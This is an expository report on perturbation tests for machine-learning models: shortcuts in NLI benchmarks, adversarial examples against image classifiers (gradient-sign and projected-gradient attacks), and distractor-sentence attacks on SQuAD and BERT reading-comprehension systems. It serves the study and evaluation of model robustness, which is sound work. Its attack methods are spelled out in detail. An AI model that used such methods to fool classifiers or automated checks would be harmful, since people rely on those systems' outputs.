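# Small changes to test items as evidence of whether a model has learned the intended task

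## Tasks, benchmarks and three kinds of small change

A perturbation test checks whether a machine-learning model has learned the skill a test is meant to measure. A researcher slightly alters a test question, by hand or by rule, and checks whether the model's answer changes or stays the same, as the alteration requires. Researchers have used perturbation tests on image classifiers, systems that answer questions about a text and, more recently, models that solve mathematics problems. The aim is to find high scores that a model achieved without using the intended skill.

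A model can score high on a benchmark without having learned the task it is meant to measure. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) define a task as a language-related skill that one wants a model to show, given some format of input and output. A benchmark is an attempt to measure that skill with one dataset and one scoring rule. Each question in the dataset is an item, and the answer that counts as correct is its gold label. For example, a collection of passages and multiple-choice questions, scored by the share of right answers, is a benchmark for the task of reading comprehension. Bowman and Dahl point out that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task. Psychologists, who have the same problem with personality tests, call this property construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean,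 Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented some evidence of construct validity.

Many of the examples below come from natural language inference (NLI). In this task, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the gold label is "neutral".

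### Why a held-out test set does not settle the matter

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to shuffle the collected items, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. This detects a model that has only memorised its training items, but not one that relies on a pattern running through the whole collection, because the same people wrote both sets under the same instructions and with the same habits.

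For instance, writers who have to produce a sentence that contradicts another one often just negate it. The word "not" then predicts the label "contradiction" because of how people write under instructions. Researchers call such a pattern an artefact, and they call a decision rule that scores well by using artefacts a shortcut. Reading through the items will not reveal an artefact, since each item looks fine by itself. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) observe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that artefacts are visible only in aggregate, and that learning algorithms find recurring patterns in the aggregate.

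A hypothetical example shows how well a shortcut can score. Suppose a simplified NLI benchmark has two labels and 1,000 test items, half of them contradictions and half entailments. The word "not" occurs in 400 of the hypotheses, and 90% of those 400 items are contradictions. This gives 360 contradictions and 40 entailments with "not", and 140 contradictions and 460 entailments without it. A rule that ignores the premise could answer "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not" and "entailment" otherwise. It would get 360 + 460 = 820 items right, or 82%, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. The rule would score about as well on the training items, so comparing training and test scores would not reveal the shortcut. On a test in which "not" appeared equally often with both labels, the same rule would score 50%.

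The same method works with pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy dataset in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. A model could tell them apart by shape, by position or, because the moons are smaller, by counting white pixels. All three rules do well on new pictures with the same layout, so separating them requires pictures that break that layout.

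Would more data help? Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a small model of biased writing that suggests otherwise. Imagine that writers draw items from an unbiased stock, in which a given word goes with each of two labels half the time, and that they throw back a fraction *r* of the items that pair the word with the label they find less natural. Among the items they keep, the probability of the favoured label, given the word, is

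1 / (2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0 this is one half. To get the 90% in the example above, the writers would have to throw back eight out of nine. The formula does not depend on the number of items, so ten times as many items from the same writers would only give a more precise estimate of the 90%. The authors claim only that the result resembles what biased writing produces, not that people write this way.

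They also turn the idea into a test for artefacts. If a word occurs *n* times and goes with some label in a share *p* of those cases, while an even split would give *p*₀, one computes

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

For "not" in the example, *z* = 0.4/0.025 = 16, far larger than chance would produce. Even small biases are detectable in large datasets. For example, a word that occurs 10,000 times and appears with one of two labels 52% of the time has *z* = 4.

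This test rests on the strong assumption that no single word in a language task should carry any information about the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, thinks this assumption is too broad. In a set of restaurant reviews, for example, both "pizza" and "amazing" may go with positive ratings. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" preserves the sentiment, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. Statistics on single words cannot distinguish these two correlations, so deciding which one is a problem requires some knowledge of the task.

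Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make this point using two probabilities in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* A word's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change the label, and its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" in an NLI item often has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, so even an ideal reader has to use it. This seems correct, and it shows more exactly what is wrong with the 82% rule, which is right to use "not" but ignores the rest of the item.

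### Three ways to change an item

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, which are two words or sentences that differ in a single respect, such as "pat" and "bat", or "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". If a speaker hears a difference in meaning or acceptability, the linguist knows what caused it. A perturbation test uses the same design but tests a model instead of a speaker.

One example item has the premise "The museum is open on Mondays" and the hypothesis "The museum is not open on Mondays". The gold label is "contradiction", and the "not" rule gives the correct answer. One can make three kinds of change to this item.

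| Kind of change | What happens to the item | A model that has learned the task | The "not" rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving change | The hypothesis becomes "The museum is closed on Mondays" | still answers "contradiction" | switches to "entailment" | oversensitivity |
| Near miss | The premise becomes "The museum is closed on Mondays" | switches to "entailment" | still answers "contradiction" | overstability |
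| Information-removing change | The premise disappears | has no confident answer | still answers "contradiction" | overstability |

A label-preserving change, typically a paraphrase, a typing error or an exchanged name, leaves the gold label as it was. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call a test of this kind an invariance test. One of theirs swaps the place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether the tweet is a complaint. Such tests take little work, because the researcher compares two answers with each other and needs no gold label, but a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. The change also has to alter the artefact, or a model that relies on it can pass. A model using the "not" rule would have passed if the hypothesis had become "On Mondays the museum is not open", because that sentence keeps the word "not".

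In a near miss, an equally small edit changes the gold label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this a *sensitivity test* and says the edit should be the smallest one that flips the true label. Niu and Bansal (2018) call such edits "Should-Change" in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. They change "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee", and a dialogue system that replies to both the same way must be ignoring the negation.

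Near misses can expose shortcuts because they can change the correct label while leaving the artefact in place. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend keeping the edits small for this reason. In the invented benchmark, suppose someone edits the premise of all 1,000 items so that every label flips, and leaves the hypotheses alone. The "not" rule uses only the hypotheses, so it gives the same 1,000 answers. It is now wrong on the 820 items it used to get right, and it scores 18%. A model whose answers became random after the edits would score near 50%, so a score far below that suggests the model relies systematically on something the edits did not change.

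Information-removing changes delete what a person would need to answer. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly remove the word that matters least to the model, as long as its answer stays the same, and then test whether people can still answer from the words that are left. When the necessary information is gone, the model should be uncertain, with its probability spread widely over the possible answers. This is hard to score from the answer alone, because a model with two labels has to pick one, so the researcher must also look at its confidence. If the labels include "neutral", that is arguably a reasonable answer to a hypothesis whose premise has been removed.

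The last column of the table slightly oversimplifies the contrast between oversensitivity and overstability. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which uses this contrast, adds a distracting sentence to a passage without changing the question or its correct answer. By the definitions above, that is a label-preserving change, and a model that is misled by it has changed its answer when it should not have. Jia and Liang nevertheless call the error overstability because the model has failed to notice a difference. It treats a sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 as if it were about Tesla in 1880. Overstability therefore has to cover both keeping an answer that should change and ignoring a difference that matters.

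### What failing shows, and what passing shows

The argument from a failed test is that a model which had learned the task would answer the changed item correctly, so a model that answers it incorrectly has not learned the task, or not all of it. The argument depends on its first premise, which is true only under certain conditions.

The changed item has to be valid, meaning that its new gold label is correct. This is easy to get wrong with text, since changing a single word can shift a sentence's meaning further than the editor intended. Some questions have no clear answer, such as Bowman and Dahl's example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would say no, but some regulators have said yes. If an edit turns a clear item into one like that, we learn nothing from the model's answer.

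People must also still be able to answer the changed items, and the only way to know is to test people on them. If their score falls too, only the amount by which the model's score falls further is evidence against the model. When a change is meant to remove the information needed to answer, people must instead fail; otherwise the edit has not removed enough.

The hardest condition to meet is that the changed item should be no harder than the original. Mathematics contest problems often have numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, as Bean and colleagues note of an exam that forbids calculators. With larger numbers, a model that understands the method may still make a multiplication error. Joshi and colleagues find a similar difficulty in language. To test whether a model relies on "not" alone, researchers have to keep "not" and change something else in the sentence so that the label changes,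 and that other feature may be new to the model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of items meant to expose reliance on words shared by premise and hypothesis, some of which also require understanding passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers". If such sentences are rare in the training data, a wrong answer may come from trouble with passives. That could still count as failing the task, since passives are part of English, but it is not evidence that the model used the particular shortcut the researchers had in mind. To show that, they would want control items with the same construction in which the shortcut gives the right answer.

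It also matters who picks the items. Bowman and Dahl remark that any model that makes mistakes could be given a benchmark consisting entirely of its own mistakes. A score of zero on that benchmark would be weak evidence of how often the model goes wrong.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. Gardner and colleagues write that their sets of near misses, called contrast sets, have "only negative predictive power". They can reveal that a model's boundary between labels is wrong near some item, but they cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every nearby variant. If an item has 20 words and each has 50 plausible substitutes, there are 1,000 variants that differ in one word and 475,000 that differ in two, and an expert might write ten of them. The original test set and the other kinds of perturbation have the same limitation. A complete list of tests is not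 a realistic goal either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber argue that anyone who could write one would already have a program of hand-written rules that performs the task.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore caution against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result, a rule they adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule for studying animals. Applied without limit, the rule would make it impossible to show that a model has the ability, since one can always imagine another shortcut. But passing a changed item rules out every shortcut that would have failed it. A model that answers both the original museum item and its near miss correctly is not using the "not" rule on them, though it may be using another shortcut. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how many plausible shortcuts the change would have caught.

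## Image classifiers and changes too small to see

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ship". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied neural networks that scored well on pictures outside their training data. The researchers could make such a network give a wrong label of their choosing by changing a picture so little that people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

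Their method starts from a picture *x* that the network *f* classifies correctly, and a wrong label *l*. It then looks for the smallest change *r* that produces the wrong label:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

where every pixel has to stay between 0 and 1. The size ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so the authors minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for *l*, a number that falls as the network becomes more confident in *l*. They adjusted the weight until the network answered *l*. In this way they got AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

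Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes calculated to cause them. One network in the same study read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with a test error of 1.54% and made no mistakes on its training images. Calculated changes averaging 0.065 per pixel made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on those images, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of them.

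The changes also worked, to a lesser extent, on networks other than the one they were calculated for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. The second network misclassified 5.9% of images with changes calculated for the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. So the weakness is not specific to one network or one sample of images, although both halves came from the same collection and could share its artefacts.

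Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason why many tiny changes can have a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each of *n* pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel moves by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, with *ε* = 0.25 and weights of size 0.1, the sum grows by 19.6. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7.

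Neural networks are not linear, but the authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the change in one step:

*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

Here *J* is the loss of a network with parameters *θ* on picture *x* with correct label *y*, and the gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. With *ε* = 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label".

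In adversarial training, the network is trained on pictures that are altered anew as training proceeds but keep their original labels. This lowered the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on pictures with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%.

### The worst case within a distance epsilon

Later work turned these findings into a standard test. A classifier *f* is robust at a picture *x* with gold label *y* if

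*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every change *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The pictures within the distance limit form the epsilon-ball around *x*. Researchers usually measure distance either by the Euclidean size of the change, ‖*δ*‖₂, or by the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the classifier correctly labels every picture in the surrounding ball.

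In this report's terms, every *δ* is supposed to preserve the label, and every failure to be a case of oversensitivity. But nobody checks the labels of the pictures in the ball by eye. Szegedy and colleagues assume that tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as using an automatic labeller that copies labels from nearby points. Their *ε* of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, which is large enough to see, but they defend it by saying that people can still read the digits easily. The assumption that labels stay the same fails if the ball is made too large, and how large becomes important below.

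The ball contains too many pictures to test them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and letting each one stay the same or move one step up or down already gives about 3³⁰⁷² pictures. Researchers therefore search for a picture that the classifier gets wrong. They commonly use projected gradient descent, which changes the picture in many small steps to make a wrong answer more likely and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. A successful search proves that the classifier is not robust at the original picture, but a failed search is only weak evidence of robustness because a better one might succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore usually only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

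A worst-case test also doesn't measure how often a classifier will go wrong in ordinary use. The MNIST network above had a test error of 1.54% even though the researchers found a misread picture close to every image they tried. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that such pictures might be like the rational numbers, which lie close to every point on the number line but almost never come up in a random draw. To judge whether the network has learned the task, we need to know why the small changes cause it to misread images.

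### Training a network on pictures that look mislabelled

Suppose a small change to a picture of a deer makes a network classify it as "dog". The change might exploit a defect in that network and contain no information about dogs. Or it might add a faint pattern that real pictures of dogs also contain, which a second network could learn and use to recognise ordinary dogs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) designed an experiment that distinguishes these two explanations in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

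They first define their terms for a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *g* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it goes with the label on average, so that E[*y* · *g*(*x*)] is at least some *ρ* > 0. It is robustly useful if it still goes with the label after the worst allowed change, so that

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *g*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0.

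A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. For a linear feature with weights *w*, the worst change of Euclidean size *ε* lowers the average from *ρ* to *ρ* − *ε*‖*w*‖₂. If *ρ* is 0.5 and the change lowers the average by 0.2, the feature keeps a usefulness of 0.3. If the change lowers it by 2, the average becomes −1.5 and the feature points to the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor the first feature over the second.

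Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then chose a target class for each training picture, altered the picture so that the network classified it as the target, and changed its label to match. Each alteration stayed within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which amounts to about 0.009 per pixel value, or a little over two brightness steps. In one version of the experiment, they drew the target at random from all ten classes, so it was occasionally the correct one. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat".

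To a person, the resulting training set looks full of wrong labels. The researchers trained a network on it from scratch, then tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled test pictures. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and fish.

| Training set | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures | Correct on ordinary Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
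|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The last row is the most informative because the visible content of its training pictures is consistently misleading. A network that learned from visible shapes would label an ordinary deer as a dog and score close to zero. But the new network got 43.7% of its answers right, and only 16.2% matched the shifted labels. When the researchers made the alterations with an adversarially trained network, which relies little on fragile patterns, only 5.8% of the answers were correct and 65.5% matched the shifted labels.

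A further check used CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected for the same ten classes. The network trained on next-class labels scored 44% on it, and the one trained on random targets scored 55%. The fragile features therefore predict labels on pictures outside the original dataset.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. A network given ordinary training on these pictures had 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test pictures and 21.9% under attack at a distance of 0.5. A network given ordinary training on the original pictures had 95.3% and 0%.

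These results weaken the inference that a model that fails the test has learned nothing real. A classifier can fail because it uses a pattern that predicts the label on new pictures but that people do not use and cannot see. It is less clear whether such a pattern should be called an artefact, because it could come from the animals themselves or from the way people photographed, selected and shrank the pictures. A second test set that resembles the first cannot show which. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether such features are real aspects of the world that people miss, perhaps because human eyesight is not sharp enough.

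### Replies to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. Its overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that two commenters who were sceptical at first independently reproduced the relabelling experiments. No attempt at replication failed, and the disagreement was about how to interpret the results.

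Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out a weakness of the version with random targets. Altering a picture towards "dog" also shifts its visible, robust features very slightly towards "dog". With random labels those features carry no other information about the label, so a network might learn from this shift. Goh trained a linear model that could use only robust features and got 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so visible features could explain a good part of the 63.3%. On the next-class version the same model scored 6.8%, below chance, which makes the 43.7% the better evidence.

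Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a more radical doubt by getting a similar result without altering any pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training pictures that it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace explains this as distillation, in which the new network learns some of what the first had learned from the first network's wrong labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this explanation and say that the labels transfer features, as they had hypothesised. For example, a half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on its labels can learn the same association.

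Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of invisible features, since a green background is visible. In the next-class experiment, however, the original class alone determines the label, so only the small alteration can teach the new network the correct classes.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that networks learn nothing useful from some adversarial examples. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still gave the right answer. When he limited the Euclidean size of the changes, they fooled the original network 99.3% of the time but a fresh network only 1.7% of the time. Changes made in the usual way fooled a fresh network 82.5% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with his changes, the new network scored 2.8% on the correct labels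 and 70.8% on the shifted ones, because it had learned to give the visible shapes the wrong names.

He also built a task where only the training can cause the fragility. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can classify the pictures correctly even after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early produced a robust network.

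Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the defects would not remove the problem. This seems right, and Nakkiran's result even supports their account of why changes carry over from one network to another, because the changes that did not carry over were also the ones from which networks learned nothing. But this means that a failure on an altered picture may come from either a predictive pattern that people do not use or a fault such as overfitting, and finding out which takes further experiments like these.

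Nakkiran objects that the definition of non-robust features is empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural pictures. For instance, adding a useless, fragile term to a useful robust feature gives a sum that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but argue that their experiment rules it out as the explanation. If the features were of this kind, only the useless term would change in the next-class training set, the useful part would be paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on that set would fail on ordinary pictures.

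### Ignoring changes that matter

The epsilon test measures only oversensitivity. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite fault, overstability. They found that on MNIST and ImageNet they could change the class-specific content of almost any picture without changing the network's hidden activations, the intermediate values from which it computes its answer. They call this excessive invariance, and argue that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, partly causes it. Cross-entropy is low whenever the right label gets a high probability, so a network that can already classify pictures from a few features gains little by using the rest.

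Adversarial training can make this fault worse. If two pictures with different true labels lie within *ε* of each other, a classifier that is robust at the first must give the second the same label, which is wrong. If the pictures are up to 2*ε* apart, the picture halfway between them lies in both balls, so no classifier can be robust at both. The definition of robustness relies on the true label being constant throughout the ball. If the ball is too large, a classifier does better on the test by ignoring real differences.

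In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports attacks that stay within the allowed distance and change an image's true label without changing the classifier's answer. Classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to these attacks than classifiers without that training. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) treat the conflict between the two faults, reacting to changes that don't matter and ignoring changes that do, as fundamental. High robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned the task unless it is paired with a test on near misses, where a small change alters the correct label.

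### Are people and machines tested on equal terms?

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who knows English grammar well may still lose track of a long sentence when tired. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. On this view, a machine's mistake may reflect the conditions of the test rather than a lack of the relevant knowledge, and a person's success may also be due to the test conditions rather than to knowledge.

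These experiments test networks and people under unequal conditions. The network receives exact pixel values, while the human eye may not detect a change of one or two brightness steps. If people cannot see the change, their unchanged answers are not evidence that they have a better concept of a dog. Researchers can also use the network's gradients to search for its worst case, with a hundred or more steps per picture, which they cannot do with a person. A similar search might find pictures that fool people too.

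But receiving exact pixel values does not force a network to be fragile. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, an adversarially trained network received the same kind of input as an ordinary one and kept 70.9% accuracy under attack at a distance of 0.5, where the ordinary network had 0%. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower, at 90.8% compared with 95.3%. The relabelling experiment is also hard to explain as a slip in performance, because the second network learned to classify by the faint patterns. The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that a classifier which fails the test cannot recognise dogs. The experiments support the weaker claim that it recognises them partly by means that people do not use. Ilyas and colleagues say something close to this when they call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, since people decide which changes ought not to matter.

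### Robustness to small changes in 2026

Classifiers still lose much of their accuracy under attack, even when trained to resist it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes results for 17 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of such systems, on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255. Eleven of the classifiers, dating from 2020 to 2024, got between 69.6% and 79.1% of the unaltered photographs right, but only 38.8% to 53.6% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The comparison also includes stronger classifiers. Accuracy also depends on the attack. One of the eleven scored 48.4% against a hundred steps of projected gradient descent and 42.4% against AutoAttack.

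Researchers have not settled the cause either. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *VanillaBench* (2026) examines the loss of ordinary accuracy that robust training can cause. A better score on the epsilon test would not by itself show that a classifier sorts pictures as people do. The title of the 2026 comparison states this, and one would expect it from the work on excessive invariance.

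## Distracting sentences in reading comprehension: SQuAD, 2017

Changes that preserve the correct answer are harder to generate for text than for pictures, and in 2017 automatic paraphrasing was not reliable enough to produce them. Jia and Liang avoided the problem by adding a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph. The sentence resembles the question but is about something else, so a careful reader should ignore it.

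"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" tested systems built for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each question refers to one paragraph, and its answer is an unbroken stretch of words in that paragraph. The best system at the time scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so machines seemed to read almost as well as people.

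### Standard and adversarial accuracy

These are F1 scores, which give partial credit. Precision *P* is the share of words in the system's answer that belong to the gold answer, recall *R* is the share of the gold answer's words that the system gave, and F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the gold answer is "John Elway" and the system answers "Elway", then *P* = 1, *R* = 1/2 and F1 = 2/3, or 67 on a scale of 100.

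Write *p* for the paragraph, *q* for the question, *a* for the gold answer and *v* for the F1 score of system *f* on one item. The standard accuracy over a test set *D* is the average

Acc(*f*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *v*((*p*, *q*, *a*), *f*).

Jia and Liang define an adversary *A* as a function that takes an item, and sometimes the system as well, and returns a changed item. Adversarial accuracy is the average score on the changed items:

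Adv(*f*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *v*(*A*(*p*, *q*, *a*, *f*), *f*).

The changed items must be valid, as in any perturbation test, and also close to the originals. The adversary adds a sentence *s* to the paragraph *p* and leaves the question *q* and answer *a* unchanged, which gives (*p* + *s*, *q*, *a*).

### How AddSent builds a distractor

Jia and Liang's main adversary, AddSent, works in four steps. One of their examples starts with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

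1. AddSent changes the question so that it is about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with others that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. There are 26 types, each with one fixed fake answer, which in this case is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
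4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are still ungrammatical or that conflict with the correct answer.

This leaves up to five sentences. AddSent tries each on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If the first step has no word to change, or no sentence remains after the last step, the item stays unchanged.

AddOneSent uses the same sentences but picks one at random, without ever consulting the system. Every system therefore gets the same changed items.

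AddAny does not require the added text to be a sentence. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them repeatedly. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word in the question, then keeps the one that gives the lowest expected F1 score, calculated from the probabilities the system assigns to possible answers. The result is gibberish fitted to one system, and the search can take thousands of queries to that system. A variant called AddCommon tries only the common words.

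### Scores of systems and people

Jia and Liang developed the adversaries on two neural-network designs, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They tested each as a single network and as an ensemble, which combines several networks. They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more published systems not used during development. None of the sixteen systems was robust. The table gives average F1 scores on 1,000 randomly chosen SQuAD questions.

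| | Original paragraphs | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

AddAny, which they ran only on the four main systems, lowered the average from about 76 to 6.7.

The 13.1-point fall in people's scores under AddSent probably comes mostly from the way AddSent scores an item, rather than from distractors confusing people. People make occasional slips even without distractors, and AddSent counts only the worst result among up to five versions of an item. If people slipped on 7% of items, and their slips on different versions were independent, they would get all five versions right only 0.93⁵ = 70% of the time, even if no distractor misled them. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it tests people and systems on one version of each item. People lost 3.4 points on it, and the systems lost 28.8.

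When one of the four main systems answered an item correctly at first but incorrectly under AddSent, it picked words from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also checked 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer to the question. In that case, AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changes the meaning.

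The conditions for a fair test therefore hold reasonably well for AddOneSent but are harder to check for AddAny. Jia and Liang found no contradictions in 100 of AddAny's word strings, but the method needs too many queries to run against people, so there is no human score to compare with the score of 6.7.

### Did the systems match words?

Jia and Liang attribute the failures under AddSent to overstability, meaning that the systems failed to distinguish the added sentence from one that answers the question. The questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly support this explanation. Of these, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. A system that selects the passage most similar to the question would show this pattern, because a distractor is less likely to be the closest match when the original text already closely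 matches the question.

The ensemble was also more likely to stay correct on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question when it creates a distractor. The distractor for a long question still shares many words with it and so looks relevant, but changing one important word in a short question may leave the two with little in common.

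Word matching explains AddCommon less well. Its strings contain words from the question only by chance, yet they lowered the average score of the four systems to 46.1, which looks more like the image attacks. The way failures carry over from one system to another also suggests this. AddSent sentences chosen to fool the single Match-LSTM network also lowered the two BiDAF systems to about 40, while AddAny strings built against the same network left them at 57 and 61. AddSent seems to exploit a tendency that the systems share, while AddAny seems to exploit mostly the peculiarities of one system.

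Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, used gibberish without such a search. They tested BERT, a 2018 language model that did much better at reading comprehension than earlier systems. To the end of each passage they added the words of the question and the wrong options in shuffled order. On MCScript, which has two options per question, BERT's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 36.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the extra words were drawing the model towards the wrong option. This is strong evidence that BERT was matching keywords, at least on that test.

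According to Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, most SQuAD answers appear in a sentence structured much like the question, so training rarely penalises a system for picking the most similar sentence. This similarity is an artefact of the dataset, and an ordinary test set shares it.

### Training on the distractors

If models fail because SQuAD contains no misleading sentences, adding some to the training data should help. Jia and Liang generated a distractor for each training item using the first three steps of AddSent, without the crowdworkers. They then trained the single BiDAF network on the original and changed items together. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary items barely changed.

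They then made two superficial changes to the test, moving the distractor to the beginning of the paragraph and using new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". On this version, AddSentMod, the retrained network scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a network without the extra training. The extra training was meant to remove a shortcut, but the network had apparently learned another one from it, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject a short list of fake answers.
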